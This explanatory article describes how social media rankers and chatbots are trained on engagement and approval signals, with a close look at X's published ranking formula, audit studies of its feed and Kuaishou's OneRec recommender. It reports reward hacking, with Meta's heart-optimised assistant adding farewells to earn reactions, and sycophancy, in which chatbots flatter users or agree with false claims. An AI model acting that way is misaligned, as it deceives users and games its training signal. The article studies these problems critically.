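# How recommendation feeds and chatbots learn from user behaviour and seek approval, and what this does to the people who use them

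## How feeds and chatbots learn from what people do

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for one person from a stock too large to look through, such as the videos on YouTube or the songs on Spotify. On social media, it produces the feed, the scrolling list of posts that appears when someone opens the app. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude writes a new reply to each message, a word or part of a word at a time. Companies build both kinds of system from records of what people have done, and adjust them based on how people react to the results.

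In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they followed. Resharing later let posts spread beyond the original poster's followers, and since the 2010s platforms have moved towards feeds that predict what each user will react to. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, traces this shift and gives TikTok's "For You" page as the famous example of a predictive feed. The older kind survives as the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Researchers often compare predictive feeds with it.

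### Gathering, scoring and sorting

A platform cannot run its best model over every post it holds each time someone opens the app, so it narrows the field in stages. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a public explainer updated in June 2026, gives figures for Explore, Instagram's page of recommended posts. A retrieval step gathers up to 1,500 photos and videos, some from accounts the user has engaged with and some similar to content they have engaged with. A fairly light neural network compares these with the system's data on the user and keeps the best 100. A heavier network then ranks those 100. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) explains that the operations need more computing at each stage, so fewer candidates go through.

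The model that does the scoring is the ranker. Its output is a set of probabilities for one user and one post: that the user will like it, comment on it, follow its author, watch more than 95% of it, give up within three seconds or press "Not Interested". A formula turns these into a single number, and the feed shows the highest number first. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, wrote up a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms and several universities, and they describe the core of the formula as a weighted sum:

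score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The formula may include hundreds more terms. Machine learning models estimate the probabilities, and the company sets the weights according to how much it values a like or a comment. X, formerly Twitter, has published a ranker of this type.

The ranker estimates the probabilities mainly from past behaviour, in effect looking up how similar people reacted to similar posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. The predictions are still poor for any single post. Users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The patterns become reliable only over millions of users.

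Engagement means recorded user actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Platforms can use it to choose which post to put at the top of a person's screen, and can record it for every post that anyone sees at no extra cost. A company may care more about advertising income or whether its users are content, but neither measure shows which post to put first for one person at a given moment. A user who engages is also more likely to come back and see more advertisements. Surveys are less useful because platforms can ask only a small fraction of users about a small fraction of posts. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its model for predicting survey answers typically reached a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. Several platforms also reported long-running tests in which users with chronological feeds spent less time on the service and were less likely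 to keep using it. Meta's engineers remark that doubling their costs might be worthwhile for a 1% rise in time spent on the app.

### Copying people and pleasing them

Feeds and chatbots learn from people in two ways. The first is imitation training, in which developers train a model to predict what people did or wrote next, so that its output comes to resemble their behaviour. For a chatbot this is pretraining, which uses a huge body of text to adjust the model so that it gives more probability to the word that actually came next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on what follows pretraining, includes an example of output from a model that has only been pretrained. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and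 a convention on plant varieties, much as a web page might.

A ranker is trained in a similar way to a language model, but on records of clicks instead of text. Its developers score it on how much probability it gave to what the person did, whether they clicked or not. Neither model's score depends on whether the text was true or the click did the person any good.

The second kind of learning works by reward. The model produces something, a score comes back, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. In chatbots the classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert sets out in three steps. Developers first train the pretrained model on examples of questions with good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number. In the usual set-up the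 gap between two numbers stands for a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. In the third step, the chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to write answers like those that scored well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point, because otherwise it can learn to produce nonsense that scores well. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, for instance, developers can reward answers that a computer checks, without using anyone's approval.

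Approval can also come from users, not just paid raters. An approval signal is any user reaction that developers count as success. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists several that a chatbot company can collect: a thumbs-up, the tone of the user's next message, whether the conversation continues, and whether the user returns the next day. The researchers, who work at Meta, chose the heart that users can attach to a reply. Their reward model estimates the probability that a reply will get one, much as part of Instagram's ranker estimates the probability that a post will get a like, and they trace the idea to recommender systems. But a ranker can only promote posts that people have already made, whereas training with a reward model changes what the chatbot writes.

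Engineers partly set an ordinary ranker's reward by hand. They try different weights in A/B tests, which are live trials that give random groups of users different versions, and keep the version that does better on engagement or retention (the share of users who come back). But feed recommenders and chatbots are becoming more alike. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, has trained a recommender first to imitate users' viewing choices and then to increase watch time.

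Approval-seeking is the tendency to produce whatever earns approval signals. The term describes what training selects for. If cheerful replies get more heart reactions, training makes cheerful replies more frequent, whether or not the system can want approval.

### What people do and what they say they want

All of these signals are proxies that a company measures in place of things it can't. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they prefer. A stated preference is what a person says when asked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists weaknesses in both. People misreport what they want and are swayed by the wording of a question, while their behaviour can only show preferences among the options on the screen.

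Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. But with probability p the item hooks the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next without really deciding to. On average, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items that they value, followed by p/(1 − p) items that add nothing. If q is 0.9, the user values ten items on average. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 then lengthens the average session from 11 items to 19, and the eight extra items add nothing for the user.

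The platform in this model is trying to make users happy, but it can see only how long they stay. If the session had grown longer because q went up, users would have been better off, but the platform could not have distinguished the two cases from session length alone. A rise in engagement is therefore not bad in itself, but it does not show whether people are getting more of what they want.

There is evidence that the gap exists outside the model. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules draw more engagement, even from people who say afterwards that they dislike them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about the top ten tweets in their engagement-ranked feed and the top ten in a chronological one. Users rated the ranked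 tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a tiny difference, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site longer. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who wanted reliable news but often engaged with unreliable sources. They had screened out the few people who showed no gap, so their study helps to explain the gap but doesn't measure how common it is.

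Asking people what they want to see does not easily fix a feed. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's tweets by stated preference, anger and partisan hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to re-sort, and a platform with a larger pool might do better. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants described the feed they wanted in an interview, then compared the resulting feed with a baseline. Of these participants, 40% preferred the new feed and 38% the baseline, many of them strongly.

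### Reward hacking and sycophancy

A measure that stands in for a goal fairly well can become less reliable once a system is optimised for it. Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to represent. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading thumbnails spread. It then began using watch time to rank them. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

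Han and colleagues found similar behaviour in a chatbot. They trained three versions of Meta's assistant with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights (0, 0.1 or 0.3) on the heart reactions users leave on replies. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users. The version with the highest weight received 28% more hearts than the baseline, or roughly 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100, but its helpfulness score was 16% lower. It also said goodbye more often, with "bye" appearing in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.72% in the baseline. One user who typed gibberish several times in a row got a warm farewell each time. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one.

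The milder version gained 9.7% in hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness, and the engineers saw no such repetition in it. The size of the problem therefore depended on how strongly they optimised for hearts. It also depended on the choice of signal, since a reward for long conversations would have discouraged this behaviour but encouraged other ways of exploiting the reward. The heart model was also bad at telling factual replies from false ones, so training on it could easily favour pleasing people over telling them the truth.

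This is usually called sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) notes that the word's older sense, calculated flattery for personal gain, assumes a human with motives. Chatbot researchers use the word without assuming a motive. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), one popular definition covers answers that match the user's beliefs instead of the truth. Other definitions include responses where there may be no fact to get wrong, such as validating whatever the user feels or accepting a slanted account of a quarrel. In both senses, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or good advice warrant.

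RLHF can make chatbots sycophantic. *PARROT* (2025), a test of how easily chatbots give in to a user's false claims, summarises earlier work which found that reward models trained on human comparisons favour answers that match what the user already believes. The best-known case of sycophancy is the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Batzner and colleagues complain that research on sycophancy has not measured how it feels to users.

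### A feedback loop in numbers

In practice, a model's output affects what people do next, and their behaviour then becomes training data. This cycle is called a feedback loop. The explanation so far has left it out by treating users' behaviour as fixed. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A viewer clicks on 11 of every 100 gardening posts and 10 of every 100 cycling posts, and these tastes never change. The feed starts with equal numbers of each. After each round, the ranker divides the next round's posts in proportion to the clicks each topic just received. If the first round has 1,000 posts, gardening gets 55 clicks and cycling gets 50, so gardening gets 55/105 of the second round, or 52.4%. Gardening now has more posts as well as a higher click rate, so its share keeps growing. The ratio of gardening to cycling posts is multiplied by 1.1 each round, reaching 1.1ⁿ to 1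 after n rounds.

For comparison, a second ranker follows the same rule for nine posts in ten and picks the topic of the tenth by coin toss, which engineers call exploration.

| Rounds completed | Gardening share, no exploration | Gardening share, one post in ten random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 59% |
| 10 | 72% | 63% |
| 20 | 87% | 67% |
| 30 | 95% | 68% |

After thirty rounds without exploration, 95% of the viewer's clicks go to gardening. Anyone reading the log would think this viewer loved gardening and had only a passing interest in bicycles. With exploration, gardening's share levels off at about 68%, still well above the 52% expected from the click rates alone. Exploration lowers total clicks only slightly, from about 10.9 to 10.7 per 100 posts.

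Dividing clicks by showings gives the correct click rates of 11% and 10%. But a ranker that then sorts strictly by click rate puts every gardening post above every cycling post, reaching the extreme in a single step. This is one reason platforms add rules to keep feeds varied. The table also leaves out chance: real clicks come unevenly, and in a short feed a good first day for cycling could push the process towards cycling instead.

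*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) reaches a similar view of exploration using a mathematical model. Because a feed shows several items at once, it can place a risky one beside popular ones and learn from how users respond with little loss of engagement. However, *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) notes that users may dislike the unfamiliar posts.

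In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated a much fuller feedback loop, starting from records of Amazon purchases and music listening on Last.fm. Their simulated users took some items from a recommender and chose the rest themselves, and the recommender retrained at intervals. When users' reliance on recommendations was held fixed, the variety in each person's consumption fell over time under every recommender they tested. Heavier reliance changed the level of variety, but variety still declined. This makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to the recommender, since the simulated users drew 40% of the candidates for their own choices from items they had already consumed.

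### Three learners

The ranker was the only learner in the example, but a real feed has at least three. One of the others is the viewer. People pick up new interests from what they see and follow accounts that the ranking showed them, so over time even their chronological feed is shaped by the ranking. A recommender might in principle score better by making its users easier to predict, but whether any does so is an open question.

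The third learner is the person who posts. Creators can see which of their posts did well, and they make more like them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. Advertisers noticed that these pictures succeed. So few people click on any advertisement that a handful of morbidly curious ones can make such a picture a success, and the ad system does not record the people who leave the page in disgust. With a chatbot, the second and third learners are often the same person, who reads the replies and writes messages that may be used in the next round of training.

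The three learn at different speeds, which affects what an experiment can find. A test that changes the ranking for some users over a few weeks will measure how those users respond. But everyone else keeps posting for the old ranking, so the result doesn't show how people who post would have adapted to the change.

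## X: a feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions

X has two main feeds. "Following" shows posts from accounts the user follows. "For You" mixes those with posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a ranker sets their order.

Twitter first released some of its ranking code in 2023. On 10 January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised a new version within seven days and another every four weeks, with notes on the changes. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates the new version to 20 January. X updated the code on 15 May and again in August, when it published the weights in its scoring formula. It released more updates in the autumn.

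### From candidates to a score

X (2026) describes two sources of candidate posts in the May code. One, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. The other, Phoenix, searches the rest of the platform. It turns the user's history into a list of numbers and each post into a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. A large total means the post is similar to those the user has reacted to before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

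Phoenix also contains the ranker, which is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. X adapted it from the published code of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. Instead of words, the ranker takes in a series of the user's past actions, such as the posts they liked, answered or shared. It then estimates how likely they are to react to a new post in each of several ways. The May description lists fifteen reactions. Eleven are signs of interest, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click, a follow and "dwell", which means stopping to look. The other four are pressing "Not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

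X combines the predictions in the usual weighted sum, giving signs of interest positive weights and signs of displeasure negative ones. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, some of which are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend on the post. X ranks a few thousand candidate posts and sends the top 50 to a final check for spam, violence and similar problems. The feed shows 35 posts, and the other 15 replace any that fail the check. The check is looser for accounts the user follows, because 26 of its rules apply only to accounts the user doesn't follow.

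The August weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react to a post in a given way, such as by liking or reporting it. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a report has a weight of −234, which people misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. The formula does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Reports are far rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large for a tiny probability to make any difference. Many reports at once could still affect a post in other ways, such as through moderation or later training.

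### Each post scored alone

In an ordinary transformer, a mechanism called attention lets the calculation for each item in a series draw on the other items. X blocks attention between candidate posts. The calculation for each post uses the user's history and the post itself, but not the competing posts, so a post gets the same score whether it is processed alone or with a hundred others.

This makes scores consistent and lets X reuse them. After a fresh request, the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes within that time and at least 500 are still available, the system skips the search and the ranker and uses the stored scores, so a quick refresh often brings back much the same feed.

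The drawback is that the ranker has no information about the feed as a whole. It can't mark down the fifth angry post in a row for being the fifth. X makes corrections of this sort afterwards, with fixed rules. In the August code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%. These figures fit a simple formula, where k is the number of posts by the same author that rank higher:

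multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

X also multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the user doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account they do follow. A later step goes through roughly the top 150 posts and weighs score against similarity, so that near-copies don't fill the screen. In August, the code could also raise one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to about fifteenth place to see how people reacted. The system may then rearrange posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

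### Learned behaviour in place of hand-made rules

X says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is a quantity that someone chose to calculate because it seemed useful, such as how often two users interact. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes the old system as hundreds of these features, which different teams built up in layers over a decade. For example, engineers used to boost newer posts, but the new model learns from past behaviour how much a post's age matters.

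A learned ranker is simpler to maintain and can pick up patterns that no engineer thought of, but it is harder to inspect. Anyone who can read code can find and object to a rule that favours some accounts, whereas a learned preference is spread across the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, makes this complaint and argues that populist and right-wing accounts draw more than their share of reactions through insults and disinformation, so a model trained on reactions will learn to promote them. This is a reasonable inference from how the training works, but it isn't a test of the model, and reading the code can't show whether it is correct.

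X's claim also applies only to the predictions. People at the company still decide what counts as a good reaction, including how much a reply is worth compared with a like. They also choose how far to discount posts from strangers and how quickly to mark down posts from a prolific author.

X has not released everything an outsider would need to understand how its feed works. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that the 2023 release lacked key parameters and the training data. The January 2026 release left out the weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) noted that no other major social network had opened up any of its recommendation code, but the researchers it spoke to said the release did little to explain how X works. The May release included a small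 working model with two layers, which helps show how the parts fit together. X released weights in August, but according to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to that release, it still withheld the live model's trained parameters, the way it compiles each user's history, the instructions for its AI content checks and several cut-off values.

An outsider can therefore check the arithmetic but can't work out what a real person would see. Copying the code and improving it wouldn't be much use either. As a commenter pointed out under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026), the copy would have no users or posts.

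### Two posts scored by hand

As an example using the August weights, suppose a viewer follows two accounts. One posts a photo of newly planted trees on the viewer's street. The other posts a jibe that everyone who votes the way the viewer does is a fool. The probabilities below are invented, and the table leaves out the less important actions.

| Predicted action | Weight | Trees: chance | Trees: points | Jibe: chance | Jibe: points |
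|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 8% | 0.040 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% | 0.020 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.6% | 0.006 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.025% | −0.011 | 0.125% | −0.054 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Score** | | | **0.053** | | **0.093** |

The jibe ranks first, although the viewer is four times as likely to like the trees and ten times as likely to report the jibe. Nearly all of the jibe's points come from the 3% chance of a reply, and the formula doesn't account for whether that reply would be friendly. The jibe would still rank first if a stranger had posted it, with a score of 0.069 after the discount.

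A small change in a prediction can reverse the order. If the chance of "Not interested" for the jibe rose from 0.125% to about 0.22%, the tree post would come first. It would also come first if the viewer and the tree-planter followed each other, because the August code raises the weight on a predicted reply from 5 to 20 when an original post comes from a mutual follow. That would raise the tree post's score to 0.113. The bonus does little for a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported a related change in July, when X had begun to boost people's replies under their friends' posts.

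X changes these weights often. Mick, who follows each release in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, recorded five values for "Not interested" between August and early December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Over the same period, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The next table scores the same two posts with three sets of weights. The 2023 set, which the social media company PostEverywhere has tabulated, is included for historical context. The December set keeps the August weights for replies and reposts.

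| Weights | Like | Reply | Not interested | Report | Trees | Jibe | Jibe ÷ trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | −74 | −369 | 0.078 | 0.296 | 3.8 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | −43.2 | −234 | 0.053 | 0.093 | 1.8 |
| December 2026 | 0.708 | 5 | −55.72 | −234 | 0.066 | 0.081 | 1.2 |

The formula now rewards provocation less, mostly because replies carry less weight. In 2023 a reply was worth 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with was worth 150. By December an ordinary reply was worth about seven likes. X also replaced the model that predicts reactions, so these figures show how the formula changed but not how the whole feed did.

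On 19 November X also added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, and by early December the system was looking up these labels for the top 200 candidates. According to X's notes, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no points for predicted replies. Without those points the jibe would score −0.069, and the ranker places posts with negative totals below all others. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was live, because the last switch controlling it is not in the public code.

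On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two further changes that Musk had announced that day. X was working on better predictions of how long people look at a post and whether they read it to the end. Time counts for little in the August weights. Each predicted second adds 0.004, so 125 seconds add as much as a like predicted with certainty. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) notes that X has not explained how much weight the new predictions will have relative to likes and replies. Reading to the end takes more effort than stopping at a shocking picture, but people also finish posts that make them angry.

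### An audit of the feed in 2023

A feed may be angry because the user follows angry accounts, because the user wants to see angry posts from the accounts they follow, or because the ranking promotes anger more than either of these would explain. Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to separate these causes. Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one takes account of whom people follow. Asking people whether they want to see each tweet helps to separate what they want from what they react to.

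The researchers ran the study from 11 to 27 February 2023 with American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the top of each person's ranked feed while covering the page so that participants didn't see the tweets in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order.

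The ranked tweets expressed more anger by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference, as well as more anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). The political tweets leaned further to one side and showed more hostility to the reader's opponents, both by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side by 0.17 and slightly better about their own by 0.08. The researchers registered these tests in advance and corrected for running 26 of them. They also had GPT-4 label the tweets, in case readers were misjudging authors they disliked, and found the same pattern.

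The researchers expected ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tuned its feed to bring users back. Instead, people felt more of every emotion measured, including happiness. The ranking algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that provoke strong emotions in general, most prominently anger.

All of this counts against the ranking because people rated the political tweets it selected below those in the chronological feed. The problem was therefore concentrated in politics.

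The audit could not show whether the effects last, because participants rated the tweets straight after reading them. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a later experiment with nearly 5,000 users that found a shift in political opinions. The audit's researchers also warn that re-sorting tweets by stated preference could reinforce echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from those who agree with them, because users lose the other side's tweets.

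### The values people hold and the posts they answer

A person may dislike a post and still think it important, so ratings of single tweets are only one way to find out what people want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) started from people's values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a survey on 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected their Following and For You feeds, and a language model trained on human ratings labelled each post with the values it expressed.

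The researchers then took the posts from followed accounts and estimated which values made a post more likely to reach For You. They used rank correlation to compare the result with each person's own values. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

People tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between a user's values and those in posts from followed accounts was 0.30, for Democrats and Republicans alike. But the correlation between a user's values and those that For You promoted from these posts was −0.15, so the ranking slightly favoured posts expressing values the user cared about less. It promoted tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted caring and concern for nature. The effect is weak and describes only how the ranking treated the available posts, so a user's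 feed as a whole could still match their values fairly well.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values that For You promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues attribute the mismatch to replies. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, yet the 2023 formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. When a user argues with a post, the ranker learns to predict replies to such posts and shows more of them, and the user argues again. This feedback loop is like the gardening one, except that the user may not enjoy the topic that takes over.

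The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The figures on individual behaviour come from 961 reactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65, and the correlations for replies are close to zero. The promotion figures give one estimate for each value and seem to describe a general bias in the feed, so they can't show that the ranker learned from any one person's quarrels. The researchers say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. X has since cut the weight on replies, which could allow such a test. If replies drive the mismatch, it should now be smaller.

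Popular accounts of the study have overstated its results. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found the reverse for likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the recorded reactions. In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers write that the promoted content is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure was so close to zero, and it had the opposite sign in the second study. The gap between the parties is better supported, since it appeared in both studies.

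Its cause is uncertain. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, Epstein said that there may be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats may more often engage with posts they disagree with. The paper offers some support for the first explanation, because the posts that drew the most reactions across the platform expressed values closer to those of Republicans. Users were only faintly aware of any of this. When asked which values the feed promoted, people in both parties described a feed slightly closer to their own values than the real one was.

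### The case for X's ranking

X's best defence begins with the formula's negative weights, which count some predicted reactions against a post. A post that people are likely to mute or report can lose more than it gains. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023) describes this as a good thing because users can improve their feeds by marking what they don't want. X has increased the penalty for "Not interested" by 29% since August, although the weight on a like has grown faster.

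Engagement can also reflect real interest. Epstein and colleagues found that people's likes and reposts fitted their values, and Milli and colleagues found that users liked the ranked feed as a whole at least as much as the chronological one. Many replies are friendly, and the bonus for mutual follows rewards conversation between people who know each other. A chronological feed is also biased, since it gives the most space to the accounts that post most.

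This is a good answer to the charge that X simply ranks by outrage, but a weaker one for political posts. A negative weight works only if the ranker predicts that the user will press a button to complain. If someone argues with a post, feels worse and scrolls on without complaining, the formula counts the encounter as a success. Penalties also seem to have done little to prevent the anger in the 2023 feed. Twitter published its weights of −74 and −369 only two months after the audit, so similar weights were probably in use then.

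### Feeds ranked by stated values

A feed could instead let people choose what its ranking favours. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a way to do this with the same 19 values. Users set a weight for each value they want to see more or less of, a model estimates how strongly each post expresses it, and the system uses the weights and estimates to reorder the posts. The calculation is similar to X's, but users choose the weights, which apply to the values in a post instead of predicted reactions.

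In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected the values they had chosen and differed substantially from X's engagement ranking. They did so because researchers asked them to, and it is less clear whether many people would set and maintain the weights in daily use. A company would also want to know whether users kept coming back.

The Stanford researchers have built a Chrome extension that re-ranks a person's feed by their stated values. Epstein says that it is not a complete solution and could produce feeds that only echo the user's tastes. Milli and colleagues found much the same problem when they ranked posts by stated preference. The Stanford researchers also suggest promoting posts that express values shared by people who otherwise disagree.

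## Kuaishou: a video recommender trained to copy viewing and then rewarded for watch time

More than 400 million people use the Chinese video app Kuaishou each day, for an average of over two hours, according to *PSG* (2026), a paper on how the app orders its main feed. In 2025 the company began moving part of the traffic on Kuaishou and its sister app, Kuaishou Lite, to a recommender called OneRec. OneRec is a generative recommender, which produces the identifier of the next video much as a language model produces the next word. X's ranker instead scores each post with a weighted sum of predictions. YouTube has also built a generative recommender.

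Kuaishou trains OneRec first by imitation and then by reward. It has published detailed accounts of both stages, including several things that went wrong.

### A video as three tokens

A language model picks each word from a fixed vocabulary. Kuaishou holds billions of videos and gains more every day, so a vocabulary with one entry per video would be unworkable. Its engineers instead give each video a semantic ID, a short code made of three tokens. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how version 1 makes these codes. A model that handles both images and text turns each video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover and five of its frames into lists of numbers. Training then makes these numbers more similar for videos that the same people tend to click on, so the numbers reflect a video's audience as well as its content.

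An algorithm next sorts all the videos into 8,192 groups, and the number of a video's group becomes its first token. It then subtracts the group's average from the video's numbers, sorts the remainders into another 8,192 groups to get the second token, and repeats the step for the third. The first token therefore stands for a broad kind of video, and the other two narrow it down. Three tokens allow 8,192³ codes, or about 550 billion, far more than there are videos.

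Similar videos share tokens, so what the model learns about one carries over to others, including new ones. But TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) points out that rounding a video to a code discards fine differences and can give two videos the same code, and that producing tokens one after another is slow. TikTok's system generates the underlying numbers directly. It found suitable videos about as well as a code-based model and ran 3.5 times as fast.

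### Copying the next video

OneRec's input for each user includes their age and gender, the last 20 videos they saw, 256 that they engaged with strongly, and a compressed record of up to 100,000 videos from their whole time on the app. For each video, the model has details such as the author, the length, how long the user played it and whether they liked, shared or disliked it.

If u stands for this history and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the tokens of the video that came next, imitation training minimises

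loss = −log P(s₁ | u) − log P(s₂ | u, s₁) − log P(s₃ | u, s₁, s₂)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to each correct token in the code, given the correct tokens before it. The loss is zero if all three probabilities are 100%. If they are 2%, 30% and 80%, the whole code has a probability of 0.48% and the loss is 5.3.

The real task is harder than the one in the invented example. In *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), a model with a billion parameters reached an average loss of 3.27 per token, or a probability of roughly one in 18,000 for a typical video's full code. A model eight times as large reached 3.19, or about one in 14,000.

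To make recommendations, the model finds the most probable first tokens, extends each with likely second and third tokens, and keeps the best combinations at each step. Version 1 produces 512 candidate videos this way.

The company's older recommender had chosen the videos in these records, so OneRec learned to copy that system as well as the viewers. The engineers acknowledge that imitation alone could not take it past the old system's limits. During continued training, they also drop the half of viewing sessions with the shortest play times. *OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the model, trained on sessions selected by criteria such as five or more videos watched, a long total viewing time, or a like or share. These filters bias the model towards watch time before it receives any reward.

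### Version 1: rewards from a second model

Version 1, which Kuaishou described in June 2025, added a reward model that estimates the chances that a given user will click on a video, view it, view it for a long time, like it or react in other ways. Another network combines these estimates into a single number, the P-Score, short for preference score. Engineers still choose how much each reaction counts when they train this network, but the network can weigh the reactions differently for each user.

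For a random 1% of users, OneRec generates 512 videos and the reward model scores them all. Training then compares each score with the others for the same user:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Training makes the model more likely to recommend videos with a positive advantage and less likely to recommend those with a negative one. Users don't need to watch any of these videos, because the reward model's scores are used in place of their reactions.

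Before settling on the P-Score, the engineers tested rewarding only the predicted chance of a view. In one trial, watch time was 5.2% higher than with the old recommender, while the number of videos viewed was 15% lower. Views were already down 13% before the reward stage, so the reward increased an existing shift towards fewer, longer views.

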